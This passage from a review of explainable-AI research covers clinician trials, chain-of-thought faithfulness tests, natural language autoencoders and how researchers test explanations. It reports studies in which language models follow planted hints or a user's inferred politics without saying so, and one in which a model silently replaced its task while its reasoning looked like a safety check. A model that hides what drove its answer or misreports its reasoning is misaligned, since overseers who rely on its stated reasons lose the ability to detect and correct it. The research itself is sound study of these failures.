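The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding explanations raised it by only about two. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without a model. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Medical knowledge helps a clinician judge whether a highlighted region is relevant, but to find the fault they must also realise that irrelevant highlighting is a reason to doubt the model.

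Other studies of clinicians are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes one study that varied whether a system's advice was right. Explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. But the review found over-reliance in three of the 11 studies in which clinicians' trust otherwise matched the system's competence, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or the clinicians were short of time.

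In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with a model's predictions and 82.7% accurate when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The experiment measured whether explanations helped them diagnose melanoma, so it doesn't establish whether they would have recognised a faulty model.

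*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Feature attributions such as heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but had a less clear effect on their decisions. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or named concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. This fits the result for TCAV, the only explanation that led Adebayo's participants to reject a faulty model. However, Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as methodologically fragile.

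Clinicians' comments suggest that heatmaps have a limited effect partly because they emphasise what is already obvious. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons compared explanations of a system that recognises anatomy during operations, and gave heatmaps the lowest average score. One surgeon complained that the map concentrated on the most obvious boundaries between tissues and less on the transitional areas where surgery is most dangerous. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians diagnosing genetic conditions from photographs of faces found a model's support most useful when it agreed with their own reasoning. The support did little for their accuracy, and an explanation that agrees with clinicians gives them no reason to look for a fault.

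## Reading the reasons a language model writes

Many people in those experiments misread a chart or didn't connect a heatmap with a fault. A language model can instead give its reasons in ordinary sentences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes natural language explanations, which justify an answer in free text, from a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. A natural language explanation that a model gives for its own answer is called a self-explanation.

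Reading the reasons a language model writes is the easiest form of inspection because it requires no tools or access to the model's parameters. Suppose the bank gives a language model the northern applicant's form and asks whether to lend. The model writes that the applicant's debts leave too little margin, then recommends refusal. A loan officer can judge that reason in seconds, but it may not be the real one, just like the reason in the bank's refusal letter.

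### Before the answer, but not tied to it

Although a chain of thought is ante hoc relative to the answer it precedes, it is post hoc relative to training, because the trained model writes a new one for each question.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each by processing the question and everything it has written so far. The answer can therefore depend on the reasoning text, but it can also depend directly on the question. For example, the applicant's postcode in the question can make the answer "refuse" more likely even if the reasoning never mentions it.

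Ordinary training rewards a language model for predicting the next token of existing text, and later for producing responses that people prefer or final answers that are correct. An explanation that misdescribes the cause of an answer can therefore earn as much reward as an accurate one. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, the contributions in the explanation at least add up to the score.

A self-explanation written after the answer is even more loosely connected to it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without information about how that process worked.

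### The hint test

Nobody can list everything that influences a large language model's answer, so researchers add one influence of their own and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this as follows:

1. They asked a multiple-choice question, such as which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly answered "Mississippian".
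2. They asked again, adding that a Stanford professor thought the answer was "Hohokam". They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer.
3. Another language model, the judge, read the reasoning in those cases and decided whether it described the professor's influence.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switched answers

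One response to the temple-mound question passed because the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. Another failed because the model only asserted that the Hohokam built the temple mounds.

Chua and Evans compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. The ordinary models also wrote out their steps in this test. The figures are faithfulness rates in per cent:

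| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Black square beside an answer | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| Long argument for an answer | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| Answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the professor only 7% of the time. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model acknowledged it close to 0% of the time.

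Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. Developers rewarded DeepSeek-R1 mainly for correct final answers, regardless of its reasoning. They usually train ordinary models with a reward model, a program that scores the whole response for how much people would like it. This program might score a response lower if it says the model followed a professor against its own judgement. Chua and Evans had no access to the real reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses. Its scores strongly favoured the responses that didn't acknowledge the cue, which indirectly supports their idea.

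In a few of the apparent failures, the cue probably had no effect on the answer, so the reasoning was right not to mention it. Models changed their answers roughly 10% to 30% of the time when the researchers added a cue, but they also changed them 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or trivial changes in wording.

### Results for newer models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 answers. Young measured faithfulness in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The other searched the reasoning for telltale phrases such as "the professor said", then sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

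| Model | Phrase search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
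| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The kind of hint mattered more than model size, which did not explain the differences. By the Sonnet judge's count, models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

Young also searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final response. The average rate was about 87.5% in the reasoning and 28.6% in the response. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but a final response may leave it out because the response is short. Either way, someone who reads only the response will usually miss the hint's influence. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*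 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to run Young's test on those companies' models.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, with cues closer to ordinary use. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model's input also includes evidence of the user's politics. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it comes either in the user's message or from a tool that the model has apparently called.

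A text can mention the user's politics without admitting that they shaped the answer, so Gema and colleagues counted only texts that stated a decision to tailor the answer. They then calculated

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of answers. All 15 models silently adopted the cue more often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user, by 3 to 21 percentage points. All 15 were also less likely to state the decision in their reasoning when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

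Each scenario has only two sides, so an answer can match the cue by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue.

They also measured how much the reasoning helps detect this kind of influence. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read transcripts and rated how much each answer had been tailored to the user. With the reasoning included, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73. Leaving the reasoning out lowered the AUC by at most 0.019, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. A weaker language model benefited slightly more from the reasoning. Most of what these models could detect was already visible in the answers.

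Asking for fuller reasons didn't reliably help. When the researchers told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between tool and user cues narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often adopted the user's cues without saying so.

### What a hint score leaves open

Young's two methods give different results for the same texts. Overall faithfulness is 69.7% by the Sonnet judge and 82.6% by the phrase search. For hints from a professor, the figures are 53.9% and 97.3%. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by the Sonnet judge and first by the phrase search.

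The disagreement is partly about what counts as an acknowledgement. Chua and Evans told their judge to require a statement that the cue had changed the answer, not just a repetition of the cue. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells its judge to look for any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford. An explanation that mentions the professor but gives other grounds for the answer would fail the strict rule and pass the lenient one. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% on Chua and Evans's professor cue and 74.8% across Young's hints, while an earlier study that Young cites put it at 39%. Young's hints were also more explicit than that study's.

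Planted hints are also unusually easy to name. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of odd behaviour in real conversations by editing the prompts. In one conversation, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, it made this mistake in one of 30. The names had misled the model, but no one had planted them as a hint, so a hint test would not have covered them. Karvonen and colleagues also cite evidence that success with hints may not carry over to other questions. One method for improving explanations gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 on more general questions.

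A hint score also doesn't distinguish leaving out a reason from giving a false one, which is worse. If the bank's model writes only "refuse", the loan officer knows a reason is missing and can ask for it, but if the model falsely cites the applicant's debts, the officer has no cause to ask. The response about the Hohokam gave a false reason by making up a historical fact to support the professor's answer.

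*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a related difference between two models that were supposed to stick to a source document but sometimes departed from it. GPT-4o's reasoning was most often about the document's structure and didn't mention the departure. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning included an argument that the source was misinformation. That argument may well be the real reason for the departure, and a reader can dispute it. But a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction would see only a responsible-looking safety check and wouldn't know that the model had replaced its task.

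### Reasoning text as stored results

One explanation for these gaps is that reasoning text was never a report in the first place. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that it stores intermediate results. If *S*ₖ is all the text so far and *M* is the model's computation of one token, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ followed by *M*(*S*ₖ)

The text is all the model carries from one step to the next. Real systems save some internal values to avoid repeating work, but they could recompute them from the text. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write what you needed to continue, which might not include how you worked it out, and you might use abbreviations only you understood.

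They illustrate both problems with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the products, so

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that writes out the sequence needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42, but a reader who sees only those numbers can't tell how the program used them. The list can also be incomplete. A program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. The symbols also may not mean what they appear to mean. A program would work just as well if it added 10 to everything it writes and subtracted 10 from everything it reads, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

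A text can therefore be essential to an answer without explaining it. Levy and colleagues go further and say, without qualification, that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. But the Catalan programs show only that the text could be incomplete or in code, not that it usually is. Language models learn to write from human text, so their words probably keep much of their ordinary meaning. In the hint tests, some models acknowledged the cue most of the time.

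### When a task needs the written steps

The opposing view is that reasoning text is informative when the model can't do the task without it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so a long calculation has to pass through the text. Chua and Evans suggest this may also be why reasoning models mention cues. Writing "the professor thinks C" may help a model weigh that evidence in later steps.

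In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) compared three small language models with and without written reasoning steps. On a set of algebra problems, the steps raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 29.1% to 48.0%. On common-sense questions, its accuracy rose only from 70.5% to 74.2%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 71.1% to 69.0%.

They also measured how confident a model was in an answer before it wrote any reasoning. When Mistral-7B was already confident in its answer to a common-sense question, its reasoning looked more like a justification than a calculation. It tended to be shorter, to support that answer and to say less about the alternatives.

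An inspector can check the steps of an algebra problem and may find the line where it went wrong. But deciding whether the northern applicant should get a loan takes little calculation, so a model may favour an answer before it writes anything. The written reasons are therefore least dependable for the judgements people most want to check for prejudice. Even when the steps are necessary, they can leave out something that influenced the answer. A model could correctly calculate a northerner's debt-to-income ratio, then apply a stricter limit because of the postcode without mentioning it.

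There is better evidence that self-explanations help predict what a model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted another model's answers to altered questions. Seeing that model's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models it corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations also help people make such predictions, though how much they help depends on how the researchers alter the questions.

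These gains still leave most of the wrong predictions uncorrected. An explanation can also correctly predict what a model will do but give the wrong reason for it, as Rudin's stand-in for a rearrest model could.

A model can instead explain itself by naming a change to the input that would reverse its answer, which anyone can check by making the change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming such changes. One way of prompting them made the explanations more plausible, because the changes were smaller and closer to the evidence people would point to, but less faithful, because the changes were less likely to reverse the answer.

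### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Fluent reasons can also make a wrong answer look right. Palod and colleagues gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance examination, along with answers by DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could check them. Each person saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four kinds of explanation:

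| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for the reasoning text, which raised the acceptance of right answers and left the acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, since each group had 25 people and each person saw four wrong answers.

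People can find an explanation helpful even when it did not come from the model it explains. In 83.0% of cases, people said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the argument afterwards.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had a language model write explanations in various persuasive styles for right and wrong answers, and 205 people rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 7. In the roughly 65% of cases where people said they had relied mainly on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The researchers had removed the least convincing explanations, so the result shows what someone trying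 hard to persuade could achieve rather than the effect of a model's typical explanation of its own answer.

Written arguments can sway people even on subjects they know. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to common-sense questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Arguments by GPT-4o for wrong answers raised those answers' average rating by about 0.46. Arguments for right answers lowered their average rating, by 0.26 on one set of questions and 0.44 on another. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt. The researchers had asked for these arguments, so the study didn't test the reasons a model gives for its own choice.

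### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, as well as by how convincing or faithful they are. They think the usual tests of faithfulness, such as deleting part of the input, are unsuitable for language models because a model can give different answers to the same question or change its answer when a comma is missing. These are good reasons to repeat each test many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did with 30 responses per prompt, but not to give up on testing.

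They suggest that a model could put the results of other explanation tools into plain language, or give a doctor the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. To evaluate these uses, researchers would compare people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without the explanations.

Herrewijnen and colleagues insist that explanations must still be faithful, because people can't safely act on unfaithful ones. That seems too strict for the doctor, who can check the evidence against the patient's records whether or not it influenced the model. It is right for an inspector judging the model itself, and for that purpose an experiment on people's decisions can't replace a test of faithfulness. In Palod and colleagues' study, the arguments for and against helped people most in rejecting wrong answers, and these also came from a model that hadn't produced the answers.

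## Whether claims of interpretability can be tested, and who chooses the explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify, using the same tests that researchers apply to post hoc methods. In their view, building an explanation into a model does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful, though it can seem to. Looking convincing shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

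Their example is attention, a component of many language models that gives each word of the input a weight when the model combines information from different words. The weights are part of the calculation and easy to display, so some researchers treated them as a built-in explanation of which words mattered. Later studies cast doubt on this, including one that looked for different weights that would go with the same decision. A reply criticised that test and argued that the weights carry some information about the model. As Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, researchers who measured attention in different ways reached contradictory conclusions. A model's earlier layers may already have combined information from different words before it applies these weights, so a large weight on "debt" need not mean that the word mattered.

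An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random ordinary words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept more right answers and do better at their task, even though every explanation would be false.

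Researchers who test faithfulness directly rely on at least one of three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out without endorsing:

- *Same predictions, same reasoning.* If two models make the same predictions, a tool that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- *Similar cases, similar reasoning.* If two inputs are alike and get similar outputs, their explanations should be alike too.
- *Separate contributions.* Each part of the input contributes independently, so deleting the most important parts should change the prediction.

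All three assumptions can be false. The bank's postcode rule and its branch rule give each existing customer the same score, but their correct explanations differ. The network whose score rises with income only up to £40,000 gives applicants earning £39,900 and £40,100 almost the same score, although extra income raises the first applicant's score and lowers the second's. The fraud alarm's two inputs matter only in combination. A correct explanation may therefore fail a test that relies on a false assumption.

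Jacovi and Goldberg want to know for which models, tasks or kinds of input a method is faithful enough to use, rather than see more proofs that it fails in some case. A claim that a method is faithful enough still needs a definite standard. "SHAP is fairly faithful for this model" is too vague to test, but a test could disprove "In 95% of applications, SHAP identifies the input whose removal changes the score most."

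### What would refute an explanation

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that many explanations of neural networks don't meet this standard because researchers rely on examples that appeal to intuition. They warn that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate.

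One of their examples is a single neuron in a network trained to predict text. The neuron responded to sentiment, meaning whether a passage was positive or negative. Other researchers found that the network detected sentiment almost as well with the neuron switched off, although it had been natural to suppose that the network used the neuron for this.

Switching off a neuron is a limited test of whether a network needs it, because the rest of the network developed with that neuron present. In earlier work on image networks, Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a penalty during training for neurons that responded much more to some classes of image than to others. The networks largely didn't need such neurons, and some performed better with fewer of them.

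To show how a vague idea can become a useful hypothesis, Leavitt and Morcos strengthen one in stages:

- *Very weak:* neurons that respond to particular features are the foundation of how networks work. Nobody can say what result would count against this.
- *Weak:* if such neurons are important, they should exist. This could be false, but some may exist by chance, and finding them doesn't show that the network needs them.
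- *Average:* if they are necessary for the highest accuracy, switching them off should lower accuracy.
- *Strong:* switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most. If the network instead represents curves across many neurons, removing that combined pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

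The strong version predicts where the damage will occur and how its size will vary, and it allows for results that would favour a rival explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a claim meant to help people repair a model needs a stable part to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. It finds that methods based on intervention come closer to meeting these requirements than most, but still have structural limitations. For example, if a "northern postcode" feature disappeared whenever someone retrained the sparse autoencoder, there would be no stable part to test.

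### Writing down a prediction first

Suppose the bank uses a neural network that reads each applicant's full postcode and branch, and an explanation tool reports that the postcode lowered the northern applicant's score. "Location plays a role in the network's decisions" would be a very weak hypothesis. Before changing any inputs, an inspector could write down a stronger one:

- In at least 90 of the next 100 northern applications, changing only the postcode to a southern one will raise the score by 25 to 35 points.
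- Changing it to another northern postcode will move the score by less than 2 points.

The first prediction settles in advance what would count as failure. The second guards against the possibility that the network reacts to any change of postcode. The inspector could also list rival explanations and the change in score that each predicts:

| What the network does | Change postcode only | Change branch only | Change both |
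|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off 30 points for a northern postcode | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Takes off 30 points for the northern branch | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Takes off 30 points if either is northern | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If changing the postcode has no effect, the original explanation is wrong. But the network could still be penalising northerners in the second or third way, so it would be a mistake to approve it on this result alone.

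Like interventional SHAP, this test can create a customer unlike any in the bank's records if it changes only one of the two inputs, and that customer's score may mean little. Changing both inputs is realistic but can't distinguish between the first three explanations. It can still show whether the network penalises northerners, which may be all the inspector needs to know. Steerling-8B's developers ask for a similar test of predicted effects.

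An inspector who changes the inputs first and looks for an explanation afterwards has much weaker evidence for that explanation. Suppose the score rises for 60 of the applicants and stays the same for 40. The inspector might explain this by noticing that the 40 have been customers for longer, or rent their homes, or applied in the spring. If the inspector compares the two groups on 20 independent characteristics, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance of finding at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An explanation found this way could be true, but the inspector needs a new set of applications to test it.

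Leavitt and Morcos don't object to starting from intuition or from a suggestive heatmap. The diabetes researchers in Oh's defence of post hoc explanation started this way and then measured the tissue. The order matters because a result can count against an explanation only if someone has already stated it.

### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, show that a method can have a precise numerical test that doesn't test the explanation. The method takes an activation vector *h* from inside a language model and describes it in English. A sparse autoencoder also starts from *h*, but breaks it down into thousands of directions that need labels.

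It uses two modified copies of the language model. The first, the verbaliser, receives *h* in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description a few fragments long. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector *ĥ*. Training makes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as small as possible, and the developers measure success by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

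where *h̄* is the average activation. If activations are an average squared distance of 10 from *h̄*, and the reconstructions miss by 3, the fraction is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The developers make it readable by first training the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, then penalising it for moving too far from that style.

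Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good score shows only that a description identifies the right activation. They imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only by changing the reconstructed vector.

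For the bank, a description might read "northern postcode; checking that the address is complete". It could score well because the postcode identifies the activation, even if the model was lowering the applicant's chances.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature associated with Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have had this effect. The experiment could therefore have refuted the explanation, whereas a reconstruction score can't refute a claim about what an activation does.

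Some of the developers' own results support the criticism. They removed individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. True claims about the text mattered more than false ones, but false claims mattered more when they were on a related subject than on an unrelated one. This suggests that a false claim can still help the reconstruction if it is close to the right subject. The trends were noisy, and the test covered only claims about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented details also stayed about the same throughout training.

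The developers acknowledge these problems and advise people to look for recurring themes in the descriptions, treat them as hypotheses and check them by other means. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, reconstructed a vector from each version, and used the difference between the vectors to steer the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but they doubt that the results justify words such as "belief", because a simpler representation of the instructions could produce the same results.

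They also argue that independent checks are missing where people most need them, such as when a model may be hiding an objective. This seems overstated, because they propose changing the part of a description about what an activation does, steering the model accordingly and checking whether it behaves as predicted. Anyone with access to the model could try this on a suspected hidden objective. This test might not settle whether the model "believes" something, but an inspector mainly needs to know what the model will do.

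Their other proposals are simple to adopt. Developers would report the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, mark untested explanations as hypotheses, and publish how often the checkable details are invented. An explanation used in an audit would first have to pass an intervention test.

### How often researchers test explanations

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, examined how much testing the field does. The team, which includes Rudin, collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. Some of the results were:

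| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Evaluates faithfulness | 56% |
| Mainly studies models that are interpretable by construction | 50% |
| Mainly studies post hoc explanations of black boxes | 25% |
| Gives a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them. An error rate of about 12% hardly affects the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it matters more for the smallest figures. If no paper contained a formal definition but the language model wrongly found one in 12% of them, the review would have reported about the same figure. The questions also covered only what papers claimed, so the 56% includes weak tests of faithfulness as well as good ones.

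Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. This survey is the source of the earlier figure on comparing explanations with expert knowledge. Fifteen respondents said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. When choosing a method, 18 were influenced by its ease of use or documentation, 16 by its popularity and only 10 by rigorous research.

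Even so, 26 of the 34 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and note that data scientists in an earlier study liked explanations they had misunderstood. People who can't check an explanation will also struggle to judge whether it helped.

They propose that reviewers ask five things of any paper on explainability:

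- Does it define precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom?
- Could an experiment refute its main claim?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits its purpose?
- Does it describe a concrete use?
- Does it evaluate the explanations with people in that setting?

The last two questions matter because a faithful explanation can be useless. A heatmap of a mammogram may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist has already found, but not help with the diagnosis or with deciding what to do next. Since studies with people are expensive, Moshkovitz and colleagues would also accept automatic scores, provided researchers first show that a score predicts how well people perform a particular task.

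They answer three objections to putting foundations first. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on, so researchers should discard them and try others. They reply that new methods would also need clear goals and tests, which are part of the foundations. Another is that new methods can quickly give practitioners useful results. They accept this but expect sound principles to achieve more in the long run, which is hard to verify in advance.

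The third objection is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a good theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see which methods worked, because accuracy on shared benchmarks kept improving. Explainability has no comparable measure of progress. This is their most convincing reply, since researchers can produce new explanation methods indefinitely without learning which are better.

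### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Some critics would avoid the problem by testing models directly. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people often want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and that other methods can achieve many of these goals. For instance, an auditor could check whether the bank discriminates against northerners by comparing how it treats northern and southern applicants with the same finances, without needing to understand the network. Krishnan thinks that describing opacity as the problem makes people overlook such solutions.

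In *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo (2022) discusses two similar proposals for medicine. In 2021, Babic and colleagues urged regulators to put more emphasis on well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, and less on whether anyone can explain the model. Ghassemi and colleagues compared medical AI with acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists have competing explanations of how the drug works, but randomised trials have established that it is safe and effective.

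The bank could run a trial by lending to a random sample of the people its network refuses. If these borrowers repaid as often as the people it accepts, the refusals would be unjustified, whatever reasons a tool gave for them. The trial would provide more direct evidence of this than any explanation could. But the bank would learn that postcodes were the cause only if it thought to compare northerners with everyone else.

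Trials can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including none of them. A trial can expose a dangerous fault only by letting it affect people. A trial of the pneumonia model might have revealed the asthma error by sending patients with asthma home, whereas reading the rule revealed it without putting anyone at risk. Explanations are therefore useful for deciding what a trial should look for and whether it is safe to begin.

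Mayo applies a stricter standard than falsifiability. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. In the earlier example of 100 models, this probability corresponds to *d*, the share of faulty models that inspection flags. If an explanation tool has no chance of revealing a certain bias, *d* is zero for that bias, and a clean result is no evidence that the model is fair. Mayo suggests using explanation tools to probe models and challenge their decisions rather than to imitate the models.

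Readable models need severe tests too. Mayo cites a model at Duke University for choosing breast cancer patients' chemotherapy. It was probably not a black box, but doctors were using it before anyone had properly validated it, and its developers had left out data that didn't fit.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), proposes replacing post hoc explanations for users with certification. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and people would rely on its record rather than on an explanation of how it works. The proposal is sensible, but one argument for it is weak. The argument is that every explanation of a black box is unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, but this follows only because the glossary defines a black box so that any completely faithful explanation would turn it into an interpretable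 model.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Everyone discussed so far has wanted an accurate explanation, but a lender that has to explain a refusal may not want to give one. In the talk that Jessica Hullman describes, von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, in which the provider's interests conflict with giving an accurate explanation. A lender that reveals exactly why it refused someone helps that person make the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If the reason is a northern postcode, the lender may also face a complaint.

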